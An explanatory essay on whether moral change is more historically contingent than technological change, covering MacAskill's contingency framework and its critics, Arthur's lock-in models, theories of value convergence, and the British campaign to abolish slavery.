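# Is moral change more historically contingent than technological change?

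## What the claim says and how contingency is measured

A historical outcome is contingent if it probably would not have happened without particular acts or accidents. The outcome of a close battle is contingent. The discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun is much less so, because astronomers kept looking and the evidence remained available. Historians usually argue about contingency case by case, but some writers claim that one whole kind of change is more contingent than another. They think moral change (a lasting change in what a society considers right, or in the norms and institutions that express it) could easily have gone differently, while technologies would have arrived sooner or later whatever anyone did.

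The best-known defender of this asymmetry is William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement and a leading advocate of longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better should be one of the main moral concerns of people alive now. The asymmetry matters in practice to longtermists. Someone who invents a thing that was coming anyway only makes it arrive sooner, but people who spread a value that would otherwise never have taken hold may deserve credit for everything that follows.

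### MacAskill's version

MacAskill sets out his ideas about contingency in *What We Owe the Future* (MacAskill, 2022), mainly in the second and third chapters. He compares moral and technological change most plainly in Dwarkesh Patel's 2022 interview *Will MacAskill*. Patel, a podcaster, pointed to the quick recoveries of Hiroshima after the bomb and Europe after the Black Death, and asked whether they left much room for contingency in economic history. MacAskill replied that this was "the big difference" between moral progress and progress in technology or the economy. He said that in the long run, the incentives to develop technology are so strong that societies develop it in a wide range of circumstances, and that a society that grows eventually outweighs those that don't.

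MacAskill accepted that the dates of inventions could have been different. His examples included an early steam engine in ancient Egypt, and semaphore (signalling with visible arms or flags), which he thinks people could have invented thousands of years before they did. Patel suggested that the steam engine might instead be evidence of high contingency, if several societies had one and only one of them got an industrial revolution out of it. MacAskill mentioned a debate over whether ancient metalwork was good enough to build a proper engine, and granted contingency "on the order of centuries to thousands of years" before the Industrial Revolution. But he finds it hard to name technologies since then that would not have been invented within decades anyway.

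MacAskill illustrates low contingency with Norman Borlaug, the American agronomist whose high-yield wheat helped start the Green Revolution. MacAskill thinks other people would have made similar advances shortly afterwards, so Borlaug himself saved perhaps tens of millions of lives, a few percent of the billion that admirers sometimes credit him with. MacAskill also thinks special relativity would have come soon without Einstein. General relativity was plausibly decades ahead of its time, which MacAskill considers a surprising leap, but still "only" decades.

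MacAskill's moral examples are Confucius, Jesus, Mohammed, and Marx and Engels, all of whom he thinks made enormous differences over the long run. He corrects himself about Marx, who he says will not be influential over the long term but would have been in a history not wildly different from ours. In *What We Owe The Future* he writes that abolition "was not preordained" and that the modern world could have had widespread legal slavery. In August 2022 he told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that there were, roughly, maybe even odds that a civilization with today's technology would have banned slavery at all.

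Some of his moral examples are less dramatic. When Patel asked whether effective altruism was contingent, he said it was, "at least on the order of decades", though maybe not to the point where it would never have happened. He gives about the same figure for general relativity. His asymmetry is therefore a claim about long-run tendencies. Some values would have arisen soon anyway and some inventions took millennia to appear, but on the whole a missing moral change is more likely than a missing invention to stay missing.

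### Putting numbers on it

In the book, MacAskill breaks the long-term value of a state of affairs into three parts: how much better or worse it makes the world at any one time (its significance), how long it lasts (its persistence), and how much it depended on a few specific actions (its contingency). The novel *Jane Eyre* is very contingent, since nobody but Charlotte Brontë would have written that exact book. The extinction of the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo, is extremely persistent but in his view not very contingent. If the hunters who killed the last glyptodonts had spared them, other hunters would probably have killed them.

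MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turned this into algebra. Take an event E, such as somebody's decision, and a feature F of the world, such as a law or a machine in common use. Then:

- V is the total value that F contributes, given that E happens.
- T is the length of time for which F is present, given that E happens.
- ΔV and ΔT are the differences E makes to V and to T, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

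The three factors are

Sig = ΔV/ΔT  Per = T  Con = ΔT/T

and when they are multiplied the ΔT and the T cancel, leaving Sig × Per × Con = ΔV, the value for which the event is responsible. Con is 1 if F would never have existed without E, and 0 if E made no difference to how long F lasted.

MacAskill and his co-authors give an example with four periods in which F would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value. Without E, F would be present only in the second and third periods; with E, it is present in all four. Per is therefore 4, Con is 2/4 = 0.5, and Sig is 9/2, the average value of the two added periods. The product is 9, the total value of the added periods (1 + 8). Because Sig is averaged over only the added periods, rather than all the periods in which F is present without E (average 3) or with E (average 3.75), significance in this version depends on the counterfactual. They offer an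 alternative that avoids this by defining significance as V/T and contingency as ΔV/V, which makes contingency 9/15, or 0.6, in the example. The two versions agree whenever F is worth the same amount in every period, unaffected by E.

Nobody knows for certain what would have happened otherwise, so the version that matters in practice uses expected values, that is, averages over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Writing 𝔼 for an expected value,

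Sig = Δ𝔼V/Δ𝔼T  Per = 𝔼T  Con = Δ𝔼T/𝔼T

and the product is Δ𝔼V, the change in expected value. Con in this sense is a ratio of two averages, which in general differs from the average of the ratio ΔT/T, and MacAskill and colleagues warn against mixing them up.

Con can vary widely, as two invented cases show. Suppose an engineer brings an invention forward by 20 years, and people then use it for 10,000 years. Without her, they would have used it for 9,980 years, so Con is 20/10,000, or 0.002. Now suppose a reformer establishes a value that lasts 10,000 years. Without him, it would have had a 50% chance of arising at about the same time and a 50% chance of never arising. Its expected duration without him is therefore 5,000 years, and Con is 5,000/10,000, or 0.5. If a year of the invention is worth as much as a year of the value, the reformer has done 250 times as much good as the engineer.

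### Later or never

That factor of 250 comes entirely from assuming that the invention would have been late, while the value might have been absent for good. Timing contingency means an outcome would have happened anyway, but earlier or later, while outcome contingency means it might never have happened. MacAskill's informal definition in the book does not distinguish the two, since it counts something as very contingent if it would not otherwise have occurred "for a very long time, or ever".

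Two reviewers of the book questioned how long slavery would have lasted without the abolitionists. The reviewer for the blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Book Review: What We Owe The Future*, thought MacAskill had amply shown that the abolitionists made slavery end sooner, but wondered whether it would otherwise have survived to 1950, or to today. The philosopher Michael Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, found it hard to believe that abolition would never have happened. He saw many people in the movements for women's rights, gay rights and animal rights reaching the same ideas at around the same time, and put the contingency of such changes "on the order of decades". Even if the early abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years, he argued, that would be a magnificent achievement but a disappointing one for somebody trying to show that people can influence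 the world a million years from now.

Plant's arithmetic follows from the formula. With a fixed head start, ΔT stays the same while T grows, so Con shrinks toward zero the longer the thing lasts, but a chance that the thing would otherwise never have arisen does not shrink. The figures below are again invented and apply equally to a value or a machine.

| What would have happened without the event | Con if the thing lasts 10,000 years | Con if it lasts 1,000,000 years |
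|---|---|---|
| It arrives 20 years later | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| It arrives 300 years later | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 99% chance it arrives 300 years later, 1% chance it never arrives | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Even chance it arrives at the same time, even chance it never arrives | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the row with the 1% chance, the possibility that the change never happens outweighs a near-certain delay of three centuries, because the span is a million years. So Plant could be right that abolition was probably just a matter of time, and MacAskill could still get a contingency large enough for his purposes from the small remaining doubt. The same applies to technology. If there was a 1% chance that nobody would ever have built a working steam engine, the steam engine also has a contingency of about 0.01. Over very long spans, whether moral change is more contingent than technological change depends on which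 was more likely never to happen. Historical evidence covers a few thousand years at most, and it mostly bears on how long a change might have been delayed.

MacAskill's even odds on slavery show the difference between timing and outcome contingency. A world that reaches our level of technology with slavery intact might still abolish it a century later. To conclude that it never would, one needs a reason to think later abolition would be blocked. MacAskill's reason is lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change. In a later essay, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins but still leaves the ball in one slot. If advanced AI or some other development fixed values in place this century, a moral change due in the next one would come too late, and timing contingency would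 become outcome contingency.

### Replaying the tape

The standard way to think about historical contingency comes from palaeontology. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to the seas of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about half a billion years old, erasing everything that had happened since, and letting the tape run again. He expected a radically different history. In a passage quoted in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, he wrote that the chance of "anything like human intelligence" appearing in the replay is vanishingly small.

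Gould's replay experiment involves more than one idea of contingency. Dresow (2023), in *Stray Thoughts on Contingency Following the MBL-ASU History of Biology Seminar*, distinguishes a minimal sense, in which an outcome could have been otherwise, from a stronger one, in which it was also unlikely because many details had to line up to produce it. Almost everything in human history is contingent in the minimal sense, so only the stronger sense is useful for comparing values with technology. The philosopher of biology John Beatty adds in *Replaying Life's Tape* that Gould's replay starts from an identical point and still comes out differently, because chance events along the way can change the outcome. This goes beyond the familiar point that small differences at the start can lead to large ones later.

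Researchers cannot rerun human history, so they rely on approximations, such as continents that had no contact for thousands of years, inventors who had never heard of each other, and small artificial societies that experimenters can restart repeatedly. In each case, someone has to decide what counts as the same result, and how contingent a result looks depends heavily on how specifically one describes it. If the last ten thousand years happened again, the development of some writing system looks close to inevitable, but this alphabet, with these 26 letters in this order, looks very unlikely to recur. The same is true of morality. Universal abolition looks far less likely to recur than some limit on bondage, which looks about as likely as writing, since a great many societies have had rules about whom one may enslave or how a master may treat a slave.

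So describing technology broadly and values narrowly can easily create an artificial asymmetry, and MacAskill's examples tend to do this. When he says that the Green Revolution would have happened without Borlaug, he means that "similar" agricultural advances would have happened, but his moral counterfactuals concern abolition, or the particular religions that Jesus and Mohammed founded. Described just as narrowly, technology also has plenty of accidents, such as the QWERTY keyboard. MacAskill told Wiblin that he had looked for plausible cases of technological lock-in and found "approximately zero". He didn't count QWERTY because he saw no good argument that the rival Dvorak layout is better. In his own framework, though, that mostly shows that the choice of layout has little significance, and QWERTY may well still be an accident that has lasted.

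The right level of description is presumably the one at which the differences matter, and that level may differ between technology and morality. Nearly any writing system will do most of what an alphabet does, but "some limit on bondage" is compatible with millions of people being enslaved, so somebody who cares about slavery can't treat it as a near substitute for abolition. If technologies generally have close substitutes and values generally don't, then the asymmetry is real and doesn't just result from how the changes are described. Showing this requires cases, and a fair test has to fix the level of description for both domains before looking at the results.

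### Having an idea and acting on it

A similar mismatch arises between having an idea and getting a society to adopt it. MacAskill himself relies on this difference. The Mohists, a school of philosophers in ancient China, defended impartial concern for everyone and helped fortify cities under siege. Peter Singer argued in the 1970s that people in rich countries should give away most of their income. By MacAskill's account, neither set off anything like effective altruism, which began only around 2010. Antislavery is another example. The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that most eighteenth-century Britons sensed on some level that slavery was wrong but for a long time did nothing about it.

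In cases like these, the idea comes easily and its adoption is the contingent part. The same can be true of technology. Nobody put the ancient steam engine to work, and Patel's question about it was really about adoption. Comparisons that mix the two stages can mislead. If one compares how often inventors independently hit on the same device with the one time a mass movement abolished slavery, technology will look inevitable and moral change will look like a fluke, but this comparison counts ideas for technology and adoption for morality. The moral counterpart of two people inventing the telephone is two people concluding that slavery is wrong, which has surely happened many times.

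Even adoption can be contingent on different things. Wyman-McCarthy notes that MacAskill stresses the choices activists made, whereas Christopher Brown, the historian he relies on most, stresses the unusual moment after Britain lost its American colonies. The change would be contingent in either case, but it is less encouraging for would-be reformers if it depended on the outcome of a war than if it depended on activists' choices.

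### Copies and separate cases

When many societies end up with the same practice, we can infer that something pushed them all toward it only if they adopted it separately. But societies copy their neighbours, obey their conquerors and inherit customs from common ancestors. Twenty countries that got a law from one empire count as one case. Social scientists call this the problem of non-independence.

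In defending his side of the argument, MacAskill told Wiblin that much of what looks like moral convergence is a single culture becoming powerful and exporting its ways. His example is monogamy, which was the exception among past societies and spread through European colonialism and through imitation by countries that admired Europe's economic and military success. This is a good point, but technology spread by the same routes. Every country now has railways, but that is almost no evidence that every country would have invented them. If we exclude monogamy as evidence of convergence because it was copied, we must also exclude railways, which leaves a much smaller set of moral and technological cases in which people had no contact.

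Moral and technological change also affect each other. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill treats technology as a cause of lock-in but overlooks how often values shape technology. MacAskill partly concedes this when he tells Patel that Baghdad's scientific golden age may have ended because its rulers began to reward theology instead. If a culture's values help determine which machines it builds and when, and those values are contingent, then its technology will be somewhat contingent too, at least in its timing.

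### Who thinks what

Moral change and technological change could each be highly contingent or not, which gives four possible positions. MacAskill thinks that values are contingent but that technology, in the long run, is not.

The view that moral and technological change are both contingent can appeal to Gould, who saw contingency as the essence of history. But his argument was about animals, and extending it to steam engines requires accounting for the fact that inventions, unlike mutations, usually result from someone pursuing a goal.

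Among living writers, Plant comes closest to advocating the view that neither moral nor technological change is contingent. He expects that moral changes would have arrived within decades of when they did, though he doesn't discuss technology. MacAskill offered a theoretical basis for the view when he volunteered to give Wiblin the strongest arguments against his own position. Perhaps moral truth is an attractor, he said, so we should expect people ten thousand years from now to have very good ethics, just as we expect them to have very good chemistry. He gives this argument some weight, but less than other longtermists do. Modernization theory, which holds that economic development moves values in a predictable direction, supports a similar conclusion without relying on moral truth.

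The remaining view is that technology is contingent and values are not. It has no obvious defender, but it isn't absurd. Someone could hold it if they thought that the Industrial Revolution was a freak event and that people anywhere who argue for long enough will come to see that slavery is wrong.

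## Theoretical reasons to expect a difference

The simplest argument that technology converges is that nature is the same everywhere. Copper melts at the same temperature in China and Peru, and a badly built bridge falls down whatever its builders believe, so people experimenting on different continents get much the same feedback. They also tend to want the same things, such as more food, better health and more power over their enemies. And people who don't invent a tool can copy it, which, unlike adopting a new moral view, doesn't require them to change their values. A farmer who sees a neighbour's plough cut deeper can buy one without changing his mind about God or marriage.

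None of this guarantees that any particular society will innovate, but MacAskill doesn't think such a guarantee is necessary. He asked Patel to imagine thousands of societies, only one of which is growing. "In the long run, that one becomes the whole economy," he said. For example, if one of 1,000 equally large economies grows by 1% a year while the others stand still, after about 700 years it is as large as all the others combined, and after 1,400 years it is more than a thousand times their combined size.

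A useful technology stays missing only if every society fails to take it up. Suppose each of 1,000 societies had just a 1% chance of ever industrializing. If their chances were independent, the probability that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. But if they all lacked the same crucial piece of knowledge, a thousand societies might be little more likely than one to produce industrialization.

Competition of this kind favours only what helps a society grow or fight, so MacAskill's argument gives no reason to think that great music is inevitable. He mentions a theory that Britain had an industrial revolution before Germany because German intellectual talent went into making great music, which "doesn't compound in the way that making textiles does".

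The winning society also spreads its values. MacAskill suggests that if the Industrial Revolution had happened in India, there might be no wide-scale factory farming today. On his view, the machines would have spread either way, but the treatment of animals depended on which society industrialized first. The core of the theoretical case for the asymmetry is that competition favors whatever produces growth, and many different moralities are compatible with growth. If only a few are, however, competition should make values converge too.

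### Accidents that decide between technologies

Some technologies improve as more people adopt them, because users find faults and engineers fix them. Economists call this increasing returns. W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how increasing returns let chance events determine which technology wins.

In his model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must pick A or B and keep it. Half of them are R-types, who start out preferring A, and half are S-types, who start out preferring B. Writing n_A and n_B for the numbers of earlier adopters, the payoffs are:

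- for an R-type, a_R + r·n_A from A and b_R + r·n_B from B
- for an S-type, a_S + s·n_A from A and b_S + s·n_B from B

An observer knows all of this but not the order in which people will arrive, which looks to him like a series of coin tosses.

While the two technologies have similar numbers of adopters, each new adopter picks their favourite. But R-types, who prefer A, choose B once its lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r, and S-types, who prefer B, choose A once its lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s. Past either threshold, both types choose the leading technology, so its lead grows with every new adopter.

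In an invented example, each person's favourite technology starts with a value of 10, the other starts at 5, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value. The threshold is a lead of 5/2 adopters, so a technology that is three adopters ahead attracts even people who initially preferred the other.

| Arrival | Type | A pays | B pays | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
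| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | R | 16 | 7 | A | 3 |
| 6 | S | 13 | 12 | A | 4 |
| 7 | S | 15 | 12 | A | 5 |
| 8 | S | 17 | 12 | A | 6 |

If the same eight people arrive in the reverse order, the first three are S-types, B gets a lead of three, and all eight adopt B. In general, each arrival is equally likely to shift the lead by one toward either technology until one is three ahead, which takes nine arrivals on average. Each technology is equally likely to win, so knowing everyone's preferences and payoffs would not be enough to predict which one will.

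The worse technology can win too. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A's value starts at 10 and rises by 1 with each adopter, and B's starts at 5 and rises by 3. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive still, so everyone after that picks it too. The eleventh adopter gets 20, but would have got 35 if the first ten had all picked B. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur adds that expectations can make lock-in worse, even when people form them rationally.

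All this depends on increasing returns. When each adopter makes a technology less attractive to the next, as happens when hydropower companies use up the best dam sites, people switch away from the leader. The lead stays small, each technology ends up with about half the market, and the order of arrival stops mattering.

Arthur thought petrol cars may have beaten steam cars through an accident of this sort. In his account, petrol gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. He also mentions the QWERTY keyboard and the 1433 clock in Florence cathedral, whose hands turned anticlockwise.

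This damages the idea that technology converges less than it may seem to, because A and B do the same job. A world that had settled on steam cars would still have had cars, and the model doesn't cover whether cars would have appeared, since everyone in it has to choose one technology or the other. Lock-in also protects the leader only against rivals that are slightly better. After the eight arrivals in the table, A gives an R-type a return of 24 and an S-type 19, so the next person would choose a new machine that gave everyone 25 from the start.

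### How many technologies there could have been

Arthur starts with A and B already on the market. Matt Clancy, who writes a newsletter on innovation research, asks in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* which options people discover in the first place. He thinks technology has an important combinatorial element, meaning that inventions are partly new arrangements of things that already exist. Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Technology*, built a model on the same idea and tested it against 2,000 years of world GDP figures.

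A hundred components can form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 trios and about 10³⁰ combinations in all, so inventors can't have tried more than a tiny fraction of them. Clancy thinks they search haphazardly. A few of the options they happen to find then get an early lead, often by accident, and keep it because early success makes further success more likely.

Clancy doesn't think a replay of technological history would turn out as differently as Gould expected a replay of life to, even though that point alone would suggest it. The space of possible technologies may be enormous but the useful part of it small. Researchers can probably discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. And inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look for promising options. He concludes that path dependence is "probably quite strong, but not without limits". The timing, sequence and details of technologies could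 have been very different, but he suspects that the major paradigms would have appeared eventually in some form.

This is close to MacAskill's view, with more room for accidents in the details. But Clancy is asking about societies where technological improvement is already the rule, and he says such improvement is "hardly a given". In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) doubts that other societies would have reached that point without the West. He thinks humanity would then probably never have had digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

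According to Mokyr, a society may fail to adopt a technology because it never acquires the knowledge of nature that the invention requires, because it never turns that knowledge into a technique, or because it knows the technique but prefers something else. He argues that independent inventions are weak evidence that the knowledge itself was inevitable, because the inventors shared background knowledge that made the discovery likely. Somebody else would no doubt have made a light bulb if Edison hadn't, but it's much less obvious that a world without Western science would have discovered electricity.

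To give a rough picture of that world, Mokyr points to places that rejected Western influence or couldn't absorb much of it, such as North Korea, Burma and Papua New Guinea. He grants that they are unrepresentative and that contact with the West has affected them, which makes them a flawed test. They are also weak evidence for "never", because they cover a few centuries at most and MacAskill allows for delays of thousands of years. Still, MacAskill's competition argument depends on at least one society starting to grow and continuing to grow, and it doesn't explain why one must.

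### Norms with more than one stable outcome

Arthur introduces his model with drivers on an island who have no rule about which side of the road to use. Once one side gains a large enough lead by chance, everyone uses it. Driving on the left is a norm, so the mathematics of increasing returns evidently applies to norms as well as technologies.

A simple game shows how a community can get stuck with the worse of two norms. People meet in random pairs. Two followers of norm A get 1 each, two followers of norm B get 2 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. If a fraction p of the community follows B, a follower of B can expect 2p and a follower of A can expect 1 − p. Followers of B do better only if 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3.

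So B is better for everyone, but if people move toward whichever option does better on average, B spreads only once more than a third of them follow it. At 30%, followers of B average 0.6 and followers of A average 0.7, so B dies out. At 40%, followers of B average 0.8 and followers of A average 0.6, so B takes over. It is therefore stable for everyone to follow A or for everyone to follow B.

One way out is for enough people to switch together, which is how some scholars explain the end of foot-binding in China. Another is for the reformers to deal mostly with each other. If a few of B's followers have more than half their dealings with each other, they average more than 1 and do better than everyone else, so B can grow from almost nothing. A tight-knit sect can therefore start a change that the same number of scattered sympathizers can't.

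Game theorists have much more general results, known as folk theorems. When patient people face the same situation repeatedly, a very wide range of arrangements can be stable, because anyone who breaks one can expect others to punish them later. Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir (2018), in *Parallels and promising directions*, write that a community may settle on one of these arrangements because of its history, for convenience, or "for no particular reason whatsoever". Its members then teach the norm to their children, who come to feel guilty about breaking it. Norms that burden only some people, such as racist ones, can also last this way.

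If both norms and technologies can have several stable outcomes, any difference in contingency must come from how often this happens in each domain. A plough is just as useful to a farmer whose neighbours all use hoes, so it can spread from a single user. Many tools are like this, although the value of telephones and railway gauges depends on how many others use them. Norms more often resemble telephones, because much of what people get from following a norm is the approval and cooperation of others who follow it. Some norms are exceptions, since anybody can give up meat even if nobody else does.

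People also tend to get worse feedback on norms than on technologies. A farmer with a bad plough goes hungry, but the harm from a bad norm often falls on people who have no say in whether to keep it. Together these seem like decent reasons to expect moral change to be more contingent than technological change on average, though we can't tell from theory by how much.

### Reasons to expect values to converge

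A community may not stay stuck forever if it has rivals. One where everybody follows B earns twice as much as one where everybody follows A, and it may outgrow the other, conquer it or attract its members. MacAskill lists conquest, immigration, better survival in new environments and population growth as ways for one culture to displace others, in passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. But he thinks cultural evolution explains why many moral changes are contingent, since whichever culture wins tends to entrench itself.

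Hanson thinks MacAskill mixes up two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and impose its values forever, in which case the outcome would depend on whose values they were. Or many groups might keep competing until the most "fit" values became the most common, in which case what anybody had wanted would matter much less. Hanson is sceptical of the takeover scenario, arguing that firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal and their values often change a lot. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far.

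If competition works as Hanson suggests, it makes values less contingent for the same reason it makes technology less contingent, but it doesn't necessarily make values good. MacAskill agrees that without intervention "the forces of cultural evolution would dictate how the future goes", and he wants institutions that limit competition so that people have time to reflect. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to do this might fix values in place much sooner than competition would. The asymmetry between moral and technological change depends largely on how many sets of values are fit. If a hundred moralities would do equally well, competition would eliminate the less fit ones, but chance would decide among the hundred.

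In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the historian Ian Morris argues that societies have little choice of values, because over the last 20,000 years each main way of capturing energy has favoured a different set. Foragers tend to value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers value hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in fossil-fuel societies value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. On a dig in Greece in 1982, Morris saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. When a student on the dig asked why she wasn't riding, the man said she didn't have a donkey. Morris attributes the man's answer to farming values and his own surprise to fossil-fuel values.

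Morris's mechanism is also selection. As Pitetti (2017) explains it in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, farming communities whose values suit farming are more likely to survive, so nearly all of them end up with similar values. If Morris is right, belief in equality was about as inevitable as coal power. But he considers only broad attitudes toward hierarchy and violence, and societies that prefer hierarchy can still differ in whether they keep slaves, rank people by caste or merely defer to landlords. His fossil-fuel stage is also close to a single case, because industrial society spread from one corner of Europe and European ideas spread with it.

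Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, explains the modern part of this trend differently. He argues that people have increasingly adopted liberal values because those values are correct. By liberalism he means recognizing people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by the early 2010s. Every country has outlawed slavery.

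Huemer argues that genes change far too slowly to explain why people turned against slavery, came to see war as less glorious and began to support votes for women. Cultural drift wouldn't explain these changes either, because they fit together, have gone in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. If each had a separate cause, such as industry making slavery unprofitable, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they happened at the same time. He compares ethics with astronomy, where ancient peoples told very different stories about the origin of the Earth but astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now agree.

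Jeroen Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that these changes were never independent. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality influenced one another, and societies influenced each other by example, negotiation and force. For example, governments negotiated the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights together through the United Nations. Many societies also became richer, healthier and more industrial over the same period. This gave them similar problems of cooperation, which similar norms helped to solve.

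Hopster argues against moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anybody thinks. But how contingent liberal values are depends heavily on which of his explanations accounts for most of their spread. If they spread because a few powerful countries promoted them, other powers might have promoted something else. If they spread because they solve problems that every industrial society has, they would probably have turned up in any history that industrialized. So somebody can reject Huemer's realism and still think that liberal values were likely to win.

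MacAskill gives Huemer's kind of argument some weight. He told Patel that moral progress isn't a random walk, and that the strength of the arguments for a view is one of the forces that shape people's beliefs. But he called it "a weak force, unfortunately", and he thinks that if history were rerun, we would probably end up with worse moral views than we have now.

A weak force can have a large effect if it has long enough to act. Arthur's random walk can show this with two competing norms in place of two machines. If good arguments tilt each step 51 to 49 toward the better norm, and a lead of three is enough to lock a norm in, the better one wins 53% of the time. If lock-in takes a lead of 100, the better one wins 98% of the time. Good arguments should therefore determine nearly every outcome in a world that stays open to change for long enough, but very few in one that locks in early. That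 is one reason for MacAskill to favour a "long reflection", a period in which humanity puts off irreversible choices while it works out what is right.

### When technology and values shape each other

The arguments above treat technology and values as largely separate, though each affects the other. The contraceptive pill unsettled traditional sexual morality. Mechanical ventilators forced doctors and families to ask when it is right to end life support. In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher complains that studies of the future often assume great technological change but little change in values. Values also shape technology, as Schliesser argued in his objection to MacAskill.

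One objection to expecting a difference is that if technologies keep changing values and values keep influencing technologies, accidents in one domain will spread to the other, and neither can stay much more contingent than the other for long.

A toy model helps to show when the objection works. Let T be how far a society's technology has strayed from the typical course of history, and V how far its values have. Then

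T = aV + t  V = bT + v

where t and v are accidents that begin in technology and in values, a is how strongly values steer technology, and b is how strongly technology changes values. Suppose the accidents are independent and those in values are typically ten times as large. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, values typically stray about seven times as far as technology. Doubling b to 1 makes almost no difference, because technology has few accidents of its own to pass on. But if a rises to 0.9 while b stays at 0.5, values stray only about 1.1 times as far, and the asymmetry has nearly gone.

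The objection therefore succeeds only if values strongly influence technology, or if technology constrains values so tightly that v is small to begin with, as Morris believes. A large effect of technology on values is not enough by itself.

Philip Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, gives some reason to think that technology leaves considerable room for values to vary. He argues that a new technology doesn't simply move a whole society from one set of values to another. The pill is usually said to have helped move Americans from chastity toward sexual freedom. But many Black Americans, whose families had only tenuously regained control over reproduction after slavery, experienced it alongside forced sterilization, as part of a set of technologies that helped stigmatize Black fertility. If one technology can change values in such different ways within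 one country, it probably doesn't lead to a single outcome for the world.

Competition limits how strongly values steer technology. A society that rejects a useful machine on moral grounds may fall behind one that doesn't, or change its mind when it sees what its rivals can do. Its values can delay the machine and can tip the choice between close substitutes such as steam and petrol cars, but they are unlikely to keep a major technology out of the world forever while there are rivals with different values. There have been many such rivals for most of history, so the objection reduces the asymmetry without removing it. The objection would be much stronger in a world under a single authority, which could refuse a technology for as long as its values lasted because no rival could outgrow it. Technology might then be nearly as contingent as the values of whoever was in charge.

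## The abolition of slavery as a test case

The abolition of slavery is MacAskill's main example of a contingent moral change. Slavery survived thousands of years of competition between rival societies. It was normal in Greece and Rome, along the trade routes of the Sahara, in much of Asia and in many Indigenous American societies. Individuals often felt uneasy about it, but nobody seems to have organized a lasting movement to end it everywhere. Then in 1787 twelve men in London founded a committee against the slave trade, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish slavery. MacAskill takes much of this history from Christopher Leslie Brown, a Columbia University historian who wrote a book on the origins of British abolitionism.

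### From Quaker meetings to Parliament

The Quakers, a Protestant group, began to question slavery among themselves in the 1680s, although many of them owned or traded slaves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown gave several reasons why their doubts lasted. Quakers had no priesthood that could silence dissenters, they were pacifists, and they distrusted wealth. In Pennsylvania and nearby colonies, slaves usually made up 5% or 10% of the population, so Quakers saw slavery but could question it without threatening the whole economy. The Quakers of Barbados, a sugar colony that depended on slavery, never became significant abolitionists.

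By the 1770s the Quakers were expelling members who kept slaves. At first this was mainly about what it meant to be a Quaker. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, took the argument to non-Quakers, and the quarrel between the American colonies and Parliament helped him make it. When colonists claimed natural rights, Benezet and his allies asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers mocked slaveholders who demanded liberty, and Americans answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side was proposing to free anyone, but both had treated slavery as a wrong that someone was to blame for, so opposing it became a way to look virtuous.

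English Quakers petitioned Parliament in 1783 without success. Nine of the twelve founders of the 1787 abolition committee were Quakers, but its chief campaigner was Thomas Clarkson, an Anglican in his twenties. It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* puts his travels around Britain at over 35,000 miles. About a fifth of the people of Manchester signed a petition in 1788. The House of Commons rejected an abolition bill by 163 votes to 88 in 1791, and the next year some 400,000 people signed 519 petitions. Scotland sent 185 of these, largely because of a three-month tour by William Dickson. The Commons then voted for gradual abolition, but the Lords postponed the matter.

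A conservative backlash against the French Revolution stalled the campaign until 1806, when a new ministry took office whose members agreed on abolition but little else. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, but not slavery itself. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka 2023) counts at least 12,124 antislavery petitions between 1778 and 1833. In 1833 about a fifth of British men over 15 signed one, and Parliament voted to end slavery in the West Indian colonies. It paid slave owners £20 million, about 5% of GDP, and made the slaves serve as "apprentices" until 1838.

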